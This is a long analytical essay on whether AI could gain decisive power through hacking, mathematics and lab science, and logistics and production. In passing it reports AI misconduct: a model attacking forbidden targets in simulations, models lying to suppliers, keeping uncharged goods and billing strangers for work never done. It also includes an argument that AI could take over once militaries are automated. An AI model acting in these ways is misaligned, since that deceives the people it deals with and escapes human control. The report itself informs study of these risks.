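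Skill alone doesn't determine whether a model will attack forbidden targets. In later simulations based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, while the more skilled Astra never did. But a person can still direct a well-behaved model at the wrong target if they get past its safeguards.

Stealing a model would especially help a developer that had fallen behind, because the developer would gain months or years of progress at once. This is one reason OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them. But if frontier time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a stolen model that the thief couldn't improve would have only a tenth of the frontier time horizon a year later.

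Stolen computing power is even harder to keep, because the owner of thousands of missing chips would probably notice long before a large training run finished. A thief can buy chips openly with stolen money, but has to wait for delivery and explain where the money came from.

The military case is stronger, because an advantage doesn't have to last long to be useful. A country that disabled a rival's communications for a week could gain a great deal if its army were ready to act in that time. If the army weren't ready, the rival would repair its systems and be much harder to attack next time. Superhuman hacking would therefore be decisive only when combined with existing forces. But hacking alone could still kill many people, for example by causing a long blackout, even if it gave no one lasting power.

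### What if defenders have the same tools?

Chan and colleagues point out that attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both. This makes security less worrying in one respect than biology, where a virus can spread by itself but people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Unlike attackers, defenders can also examine their own systems without hiding, and once they have fixed a flaw everywhere, no attacker can use it again.

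Over two weeks, AI Security Institute staff used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of a research platform on the institute's own cloud systems. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The result shows that AI can already help defenders, but not that it can defend a network alone, because staff worked alongside it.

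If attackers and defenders have equally good AI, whether they are evenly matched depends on how many flaws the defenders can fix. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and the defenders' model finds 80, of which they fix 60. An attacker with an identical model might find the same 80, and 20 of those would still work. If the attacker's model instead found a random 80, about 32 would still work. Defenders would have to fix nearly every flaw, because the attacker may need only one. Finding more flaws therefore helps defenders only to the extent that they can also fix them.

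An attacker's advantage may also be temporary because other developers catch up. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier at cyber tasks. The gap had since narrowed, though the institute warned that open models might not match the frontier's latest jumps. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model six months behind would have a time horizon about 40% as long as the frontier model's.

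This makes it harder for one country or company to keep a decisive lead, but it also gives criminals the same abilities. Developers can give defenders a head start by limiting who can use a new model for advanced security work. OpenAI chose this approach for Astra, planning to start with a small group of testers and then add more defenders. If comparable open models arrive six months later, defenders have at most six months to fix the flaws the new model finds. A bank with its own security staff might manage that, but a small hospital probably wouldn't.

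## How good is AI at science, and could that be decisive alone?

AI has advanced further in mathematics than in any other science. During 2026 it solved famous open problems faster than mathematicians could understand the proofs. Laboratory work has changed much less, because cells grow and patients recover at the same speed whether a person or an AI designs the experiment.

### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

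In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and larger square grids have slightly fewer than 2n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. The model showed that for some fixed ε this bound fails at arbitrarily large n. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts the result as a significant contribution that AI made on its own.

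By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn the coordinates of one point into those of another using only addition and multiplication. It holds that if such a map stretches small volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. It can be checked by doing a short calculation of the stretching factor and confirming that the map sends two given points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

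In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems that carry a million-dollar prize. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%.

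The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers occur, all have real part ½. In October an OpenAI model had already proved that none has a real part above 7/8 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). That limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis lowers the limit to roughly x^(1/2). There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16. The October result allows an error of about 100 trillion in the estimate of that number, and the November result allows only about 100 million.

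### A proof that nobody has read

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. His attempt at a version for people to read ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

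Mathematicians could still confirm within a day that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Computers can check the last three, but people must check the first, because a computer will also certify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In this case, experts had already vetted the statement for Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.

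The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran many of the other checks. He found that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Independently written checkers also accepted the proof, so it could be wrong only if several separate programs had bugs that hid the same mistake.

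The checks don't show how much of the proof was Claude's. *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. If it holds up, at least one person was able to reach the result without AI at about the same time.

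### How many problems has AI solved?

The October result came from a release of 722 papers on 372 open problems, which OpenAI published after trying about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which would pay a mathematician for roughly a week to a couple of months.

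Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others because of errors, which are normal in difficult new mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

A model that tries 4,000 problems could solve only obscure ones, so djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. Counting mentions favours old problems and problems whose answers other papers assume, so the ranking measures fame and usefulness to mathematicians more than difficulty. Even so, the results show that AI has solved some problems that mathematicians care about.

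AI doesn't seem to rely on counterexamples more than humans do, either. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth.

Tests with known answers have become much less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI now also tests models on unsolved problems, which it sorts by significance with the help of mathematicians.

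Many of the new proofs combine existing ideas in unexpected ways. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had a favourite trick that replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. The model used this trick and two papers that built on it to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". People can also combine ideas this way, but few know enough about every branch of mathematics to try.

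By Cotra's definitions, AI is well past adequacy at proving theorems. OpenAI says that almost all of its 372 results came from a single agent and a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). AI has probably also passed parity at solving problems people have already posed, though people still choose most of the problems. Mohseni argues that the output of science generally is human understanding. If that is true of mathematics, a proof nobody can read adds very little so far.

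### What is the new mathematics good for?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners perform constantly. It replaces a factor of log n in the running time with (log n)^0.9999999999999. Even for a trillion data points, that saves less than one step in a billion.

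In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) still expects some of the ideas to become useful once people or AI models understand them. Mathematics usually affects technology this way, but it can take decades, so an AI that is superhuman at mathematics doesn't yet give anyone a better battery or vaccine. Williams also suggests that the ability behind these proofs may not extend far beyond abstract work such as mathematics and coding.

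OpenAI's own scores give some support to that doubt. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench (drug chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

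The tests differ in difficulty, so a higher score in mathematics than in genetics doesn't by itself mean much. Comparing the two models' scores on the same test is more informative. Astra nearly tripled its predecessor's score on scientific computing but gained at most five percentage points on the three life-science tests, none of which involves growing a cell.

### What happens when AI plans or runs experiments?

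Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, is a well-known early case. In *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), Gottweis and colleagues describe asking it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days it proposed that these pieces borrow tails from different viruses. A group at Imperial College London had already reached the same answer through years of experiments but hadn't published it, so the system couldn't have read the result. But an earlier paper from the Imperial group contained a large part of the answer, and people had chosen the question and done all the laboratory work.

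Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, gave agents more responsibility. The agents chose the software and designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) by altering four known ones. Human researchers set the goal, contributed about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions, and made and tested the nanobodies. Two of the 92 bound better to newer variants of the virus than the originals did.

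Robots can do some of the physical work too. In *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (2025), Zhang and colleagues used AI to choose recipes for a fuel-cell catalyst and robots to make and test them. In three months the system explored more than 900 combinations of ingredients and ran 3,500 tests. The best catalyst gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. People built the system, chose the goal and fixed most of the faults.

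In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein with machinery extracted from cells, rather than in living cells. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and cut the cost by 40% compared with the best earlier result. People prepared chemicals, loaded the machines and supervised. Because the comparison was with an earlier publication, it doesn't show how much of the saving came from the model's skill and how much from running so many reactions.

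These are real discoveries, but each came from a narrow search with a clear score, such as binding strength or cost. All of the projects used models much weaker than Astra, so AI could probably now do more with the same equipment. None shows AI running a laboratory without people, so AI is not yet adequate at most experimental science.

### Why is laboratory work slow?

Some delays come from biology. Gut bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, but human cells usually take about a day, and a mouse takes about two months to grow up. Suppose a project needs 12 rounds of experiments, each with two weeks of planning and analysis and four weeks of growing cells, for a total of 72 weeks. An AI that plans and analyses instantly cuts this to 48 weeks. If it also chooses experiments so well that six rounds are enough, the project takes 24 weeks.

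Choosing better experiments therefore matters at least as much as thinking faster. An AI can also run many experiments at once, but this needs more incubators, microscopes and robots, and it doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

Noise is harder to avoid. Two identical dishes of cells can give different results, and patients differ far more. Under the usual statistical standards, a trial that compares two groups needs about 63 patients in each to detect an effect half as large as the typical spread between patients. Detecting an effect half that size takes about 250 in each. A clever design can reduce the noise, but an AI can't extract information that the measurements don't contain, however intelligent it is.

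Slow, noisy results also make it harder to train AI for laboratory work, because a model gets far less useful feedback from experiments that take a month and give unreliable answers than from proofs that can be checked immediately.

### Which steps did AI shorten for one drug?

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company took 18 months to go from starting the search to choosing a candidate drug, which it says normally takes two and a half to four years.

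Insilico chose the drug candidate in February 2021. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, June 2025) reports the first trial designed to look for signs of benefit in patients. The trial gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo. This is promising, but the groups were so small that the confidence intervals overlap, and the drug still needed larger and longer trials.

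| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Reading papers and analysing genetic data | Confirming the target in cells and animals |
| Designing a molecule | Proposing and ranking candidates | Making and testing the best ones |
| Testing safety in animals | Predicting some toxic effects | Dosing animals for weeks or months |
| Human trials | Choosing sites and analysing data | Recruiting, treating and following patients |
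| Approval and manufacture | Preparing documents | Official review and building up production |

If a drug normally takes 12 years and discovery takes three of them, instant discovery would still leave nine. AI could help more by choosing drugs that work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so doubling the success rate would halve the number of candidates a company must test for each one it can sell, but it wouldn't shorten any individual trial. Regulators could also speed up the process, for example by reviewing results as they arrive, but they would still have to wait for trials to produce those results. A medical scientist's job also involves far more than designing experiments.

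### Could science be decisive without AI research?

An AI that excelled at technology research, one of the superpowers Bostrom lists, could change the world without becoming any more intelligent. A country can use a new weapon, cure or manufacturing process for decades without making another discovery. In 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated a process for making ammonia from air, and it now provides fertiliser for roughly half of the world's food. A scientific AI could make several discoveries of that importance and still be poor at designing its successor.

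However, somebody has to build what the AI designs. Physicists learned of nuclear fission around the start of 1939, but the United States didn't test a bomb until July 1945. About 4% of the Manhattan Project's money went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, while more than 80% went to the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium. A perfect design in 1942 would have saved a lot of trial and error, but the country would still have needed those factories.

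New manufacturing methods might remove part of this obstacle. Chan and colleagues mention that very advanced AI might bring forward atom-by-atom manufacturing by years or decades. If a machine could make almost anything, including copies of itself, later designs would be much quicker to build. People would still have to make the first machine with today's tools, and nobody knows how long that would take. Once such a machine existed, AI's skill at science could be decisive, but only together with physical production.

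Some discoveries could be used with almost nothing built first. If an AI found a fast way to factor very large numbers on ordinary computers, anyone with the method could break much of the encryption that protects banks and governments, and replacing that encryption everywhere would take years. This is one of the more plausible ways for science alone to do sudden damage, because mathematics is the science where AI is strongest. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't provide a fast factoring method, however, and according to Aaronson, none of the October results has had a direct practical effect like this.

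The other exception is biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but only the virus then spreads by itself, as Chan and colleagues point out. If infections double every week, 1,000 cases become about a million in ten weeks. The COVID-19 pandemic shows that designing vaccines faster would help little. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, so instant design would have saved two days out of 11 months.

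The comparison is a bit too favourable to an attacker, who also has to do laboratory work before a virus can spread. That work needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and an attacker can't secretly run the kind of human trial that a company uses to test a vaccine. The imbalance begins once a virus is circulating. Governments can reduce it by preparing before they know which virus to expect, with stocks of masks, cleaner indoor air and spare vaccine factories.

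For this reason, the order in which abilities arrive matters. Chan and colleagues warn that models able to help with biological attacks might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. A model could cause a catastrophe this way without being superhuman at AI research, or even at most of biology. Turning such an attack into lasting power would be much harder, because a virus spreads to the attacker's own population too.

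## How good is AI at logistics and production?

A new vaccine has to be made and delivered to clinics before it can help anyone. Some of that work is calculation, such as planning routes, schedules and stock levels. Some is management, such as choosing suppliers, agreeing contracts and handling problems. The rest is physical work, such as lifting, packing, driving and repairing. Computers have been better than people at most of the calculation for decades. Language models now manage simulated businesses fairly well but real ones badly, and robots do best at tasks that hardly vary.

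### Why did computers win at calculation so early?

A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. A computer that checked a billion orders per second would need 77 years to check them all. Planning software takes seconds because it rules out most routes without checking them individually. If it has already found an 85-kilometre route and can prove that every route starting with a certain leg is longer than 90 kilometres, it discards all those routes at once.

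Much of the mathematics came from military planning. In 1947 George Dantzig, who worked for the US Air Force, developed a practical method for linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and the limits can be written as simple sums. In 1954 he and two colleagues used it to find the shortest tour of 49 American cities. By 2006 a computer had found the shortest tour of 85,900 points.

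None of this needed general intelligence, because distances and truck capacities are numbers and every route can be scored. By Cotra's removal test, this part of logistics is close to chess, because a dispatcher who redraws a computed route by hand usually makes it longer, unless the dispatcher has information that isn't in the software, such as that the depot's back gate is locked on Fridays.

### Why do orders swing?

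Stock control is harder than it looks because deliveries take time. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes the beer game, a management exercise in which a shop usually starts with 12 kegs of beer in stock and sells 4 a week. Suppose sales then jump to 8 a week and stay there, as in *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022). In this simplified version, each order arrives three weeks after the shop places it.

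A careless shop orders what it sold that week plus whatever would bring its stock back to 12. A careful shop also replaces what it sold, but it counts the kegs already on their way and aims for a total of 20, the original 12 in stock plus 8 in transit.

| Week | Careless shop: stock | Careless shop: order | Careful shop: stock | Careful shop: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
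| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The careless shop reorders the same kegs several times because they haven't arrived yet. Its supplier sees orders rise from 4 to 20 and then stop, although customers have only gone from buying 4 kegs to 8. If the supplier is careless too, it passes an even bigger swing on to the factory. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

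### Can language models beat people at the beer game?

In the full game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. They can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The team tries to keep down the combined cost of holding stock and filling orders late. When John Sterman of MIT ran the game as an experiment in the 1980s, teams' costs averaged about ten times what a good ordering rule would have produced.

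In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared them with more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Older models ran up about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower without any special help, and those of Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, were 77% lower. Spending limits and better information raised the best saving to 80%.

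Earlier studies found that experienced managers do about as well as students at this game, so the models probably beat professionals too. But human performance at this game is easy to beat. If the students did as badly as Sterman's teams, an 80% saving would still leave costs at twice what a simple rule achieves.

The models' results also varied widely between games. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst game. Since its average was 33% lower than the students', they must have averaged about 5,900, so its worst game cost nearly 50% more than the student average. Qwen's worst game cost 2,847, less than half the student average.

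Long and colleagues call part of this problem "agent bullwhip". They measure it by repeating a game with identical customer demand. For a given week, they divide the variance of one player's orders across the games by the variance of the orders of the player below it in the chain. A ratio above 1 means that orders become less predictable closer to the factory. If the standard deviation doubles at each of the three steps from retailer to factory, the standard deviation of the factory's orders is eight times that of the retailer's.

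Asking the model up to 100 times and taking its most common answer didn't help, because the model had no sound ordering rule. It overreacted to shortages and ignored beer that was already on its way, just as people do. Training on the game's total costs helped most, and a simple spending limit cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. A company that wants reliable ordering could also let the language model call conventional stock-control software, which already counts stock in transit.

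These were small models, and the game leaves out most of what disrupts real supply chains. *MANGO Arena* (2026) describes plans for student teams to face the same simulated disruptions as AI agents, which would be a better comparison.

### How well do models run a simulated business?

*Vending-Bench 2* tests management over a longer period. It was made by Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run businesses as experiments. A model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is the money in its account after a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and keep the machine stocked. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business.

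Models used to be unreliable at this sort of work. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) reported that every model tested on the original version of the benchmark had runs that derailed, often because the model forgot an order or misread a delivery date. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon averaged $16,484 on the newer version and GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*.

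People could probably still do much better than the best models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, almost four times the best model's score. In September the best score was rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would take almost five more years to reach the human estimate. But progress is uneven (Astra made nearly $6,000 more than GPT-5.6 Sol), and the human figure is only an estimate.

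Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models at most other work, came twelfth with $9,628. It recalled the paper about the test and treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result.

Some of the profits came from dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. A real supplier could sue or stop delivering, so these tricks might earn less outside the simulation. Astra made more money than any of these models and Andon Labs never caught it lying, so honesty doesn't seem to have cost it much.

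### What happened when the money was real?

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each set up five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before computing costs, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

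Astra ranked first because it had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but it sold nothing. It turned customers away because it took a rule about delivering within 24 hours too literally. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, worth $698, but its five businesses spent about $1,700, much of it on advertising.

Few human founders turn a profit in their first three days, so the losses alone don't show much. The advertising results give a slightly better comparison. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while people typically manage about 4%. Most of the sales were documents, so the test involved very little logistics.

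Models have behaved much worse with fewer rules. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models had $300 each and a computer, and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, and one had billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done.

Andon Labs has also put an AI called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco, with human clerks to handle the goods. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects reports from the shop. After five months, its $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Luna kept track of deliveries and dealt with suppliers, but it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk still called Luna a "decent manager", partly because it was flexible about time off.

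*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes another AI manager, which ordered 120 eggs for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Anyone standing in the kitchen would have known better, and an AI manager that learns about the kitchen through messages and photographs will miss many things like this.

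### What can robots do in warehouses and factories?

Factories worldwide used about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association. Most repeat a few movements, such as welding the same joint on one car after another. Amazon deployed its millionth warehouse robot in mid-2025, when it still had about 1.5 million employees. Many of its robots carry shelves to people, who pick out the goods.

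Picking items from warehouse bins is difficult because one bin may contain a book, a bottle of shampoo and a soft toy. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses, roughly as fast as its staff do. The robot signals for a person to help with the rest.

Small failure rates still mean a lot of human work. Suppose robots in a warehouse handle 100,000 items a day and fail on 1% of them. If a person takes three minutes to deal with each failure, that comes to 50 hours of work a day, enough for six or seven people. If the same items were spread evenly across 1,000 small sites, each site would average only one failure a day, but someone would have to be able to reach every site.

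This is close to Lee's argument in his debate with Cotra. They discuss humanoid robots, which could in principle do these leftover jobs because they fit into places built for people, but Lee doubts they will soon. He notes that human hands are full of touch sensors, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth having. A cheaper robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task if a person brings it the parts. He also points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't.

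Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If she is right, a software update could make thousands of existing robots useful at once. Manufacturers would still have to build far more. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about ten million after ten years. Three-quarters of those would be less than two years old, so short working lives would matter less than one might expect. Weekly breakdowns would still be ruinous.

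Manufacturers are trying longer demonstrations. In November 2026 the Shanghai company Agibot put six robots in a convenience store for 24 hours, where their jobs included stocking shelves and preparing food, according to Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026). A one-day test run by the manufacturer is weak evidence of reliability over a year.

### Is military logistics any different?

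Armed forces have used AI for planning longer than most companies have. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the US military used a program called DART to schedule the movement of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later said that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI.

A good schedule is only useful if the ships work. In 2019 the United States tested the 61 cargo ships it keeps for emergencies, and US Transportation Command calculated an overall success rate of about 41%. Better software could help by predicting which parts will fail. But in 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the armed services had made only limited progress with such predictions, although official policy had favoured them for years.

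Armies have more reason than shops to accept unreliable robots, because supplying troops can be deadly. A US Army study found roughly one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan in 2007. From 2011 to 2014 the Marines used an unmanned helicopter to deliver more than two million kilograms of cargo there. Ukraine now uses ground robots to take supplies to the front. People still load and repair these machines, and usually steer or supervise them.

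An AI that was superhuman at military planning could therefore give a real advantage to a country with plenty of trucks, ships and ammunition, but it would do much less for one that had run out of shells.

### What is "AI production"?

Cotra uses the term "AI production" for making AI hardware and keeping it running. It starts with miners who dig up quartz. Other firms purify the quartz into silicon, and chip factories use machines that contain more than 100,000 parts to turn the silicon into processors. Builders put up data centres, and power companies supply them with electricity. Each of these industries has its own suppliers, and all depend on ordinary logistics.

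AI would be adequate at logistics and production once machines could produce some chips and power without any human help. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines a related milestone, a population of AIs that could survive and keep growing indefinitely without people. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years.

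Today's AI is far from being able to sustain itself. Cotra guesses that keeping it running takes tens of millions of people. If they all disappeared, many power plants would stop within days because they ran out of fuel or had a fault that nobody repaired. Chips would last longer. If 10% failed each year, about half would still work after six and a half years, provided something like solar panels kept them powered. The AI could use that time to write better software, but it couldn't replace the chips that failed.

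Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how because chips are so profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. The profit motive is weaker for obscure suppliers, such as a valve maker, and for those Cotra relies on general-purpose robots. Experiments would also be slow. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, so even a very clever process engineer who has to wait for finished chips gets about four attempts a year.

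### Why does Cotra make it the second pace-setting field?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that AI research and AI production will probably determine how fast all other fields advance. She expects superhuman AI research to produce systems that learn new skills, including controlling robots, mining ore and making chips, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mostly be building enough robots and deploying the AI widely enough. More chips would also ease the computing limits on AI research.

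She thinks AI that surpassed people at all of this would also beat them in any physical contest with an objective result, whether mining ore, launching a rocket or blowing something up. By then, every country would depend on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they tried.

That conclusion depends partly on how broadly Cotra defines AI production. The field includes mining, energy, construction and machine-building, so an AI that had mastered it would already have mastered much of the physical economy. AI production is a very useful milestone for judging whether AI still needs people, but its importance is hard to rank against that of logistics or manufacturing because it contains large parts of both.

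As long as AI needs tens of millions of workers, any system that wiped out humanity would soon shut down too. That dependence is much weaker protection against an AI that seized power but kept people alive, since they might keep working for wages or under threat. Lee thinks an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI needs, because a few thousand workers would be far easier to bribe or coerce than tens of millions.

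## Would automating ordinary work matter more than automating research?

Very few of the people who keep AI running are researchers, and the same is true of workers in the economy as a whole. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI will therefore create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, such as selling houses or fixing office computers. They disagreed with the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else".

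They also predicted that by the time AI can do all of research, it will be able to do most other jobs too, because research takes such a wide range of skills.

Erdil and Barnett accept that using AI only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth. But they think automating labour broadly could make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, or faster.

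### How much growth comes from research?

Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The table shows roughly where that growth came from, using figures Erdil and Barnett collected.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Research paid for by private firms | 0.2 | 11% |
| Research paid for by government | 0.2 | 11% |
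| More equipment and buildings per worker | about 0.95 | 50% |
| Better management, learning on the job, the spread of know-how and the rest | about 0.55 | 29% |

Research therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20%. Over those 34 years, an average hour of work became about 90% more productive. Without the 0.4 points from research, the gain would have been about 66%.

This probably gives research too little credit, since companies buy new machines partly because research has made them worth buying. In the standard growth model, with labour receiving 60% of income, 0.4 points of growth from better technology eventually lead to enough extra investment to bring the total to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67 points. Research would then explain about 35% of the growth, a lot more but still a minority.

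Erdil and Barnett also compare the effects of more labour and more research on economic output. They estimate that output grows in proportion to labour to the power of 0.6, and to research to the power of about 0.12. Doubling all labour would raise output by 52%, while doubling research would raise it by 9%. Even if research were responsible for all growth in efficiency, its exponent would be only about 0.3, and doubling research would raise output by 23%.

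But AI might not increase research and labour by the same amount. A company can copy a digital researcher as often as its chips allow, while doubling all labour would take an enormous number of robots. With an exponent of 0.12, a thousand times as much research would raise output 2.3-fold, which is more than the economy would gain from twice as much labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it would raise output about eightfold. No country has increased its research a thousandfold, so the exponents may not hold at that scale. The digital researchers would also still need laboratories.

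### Are past returns a good guide?

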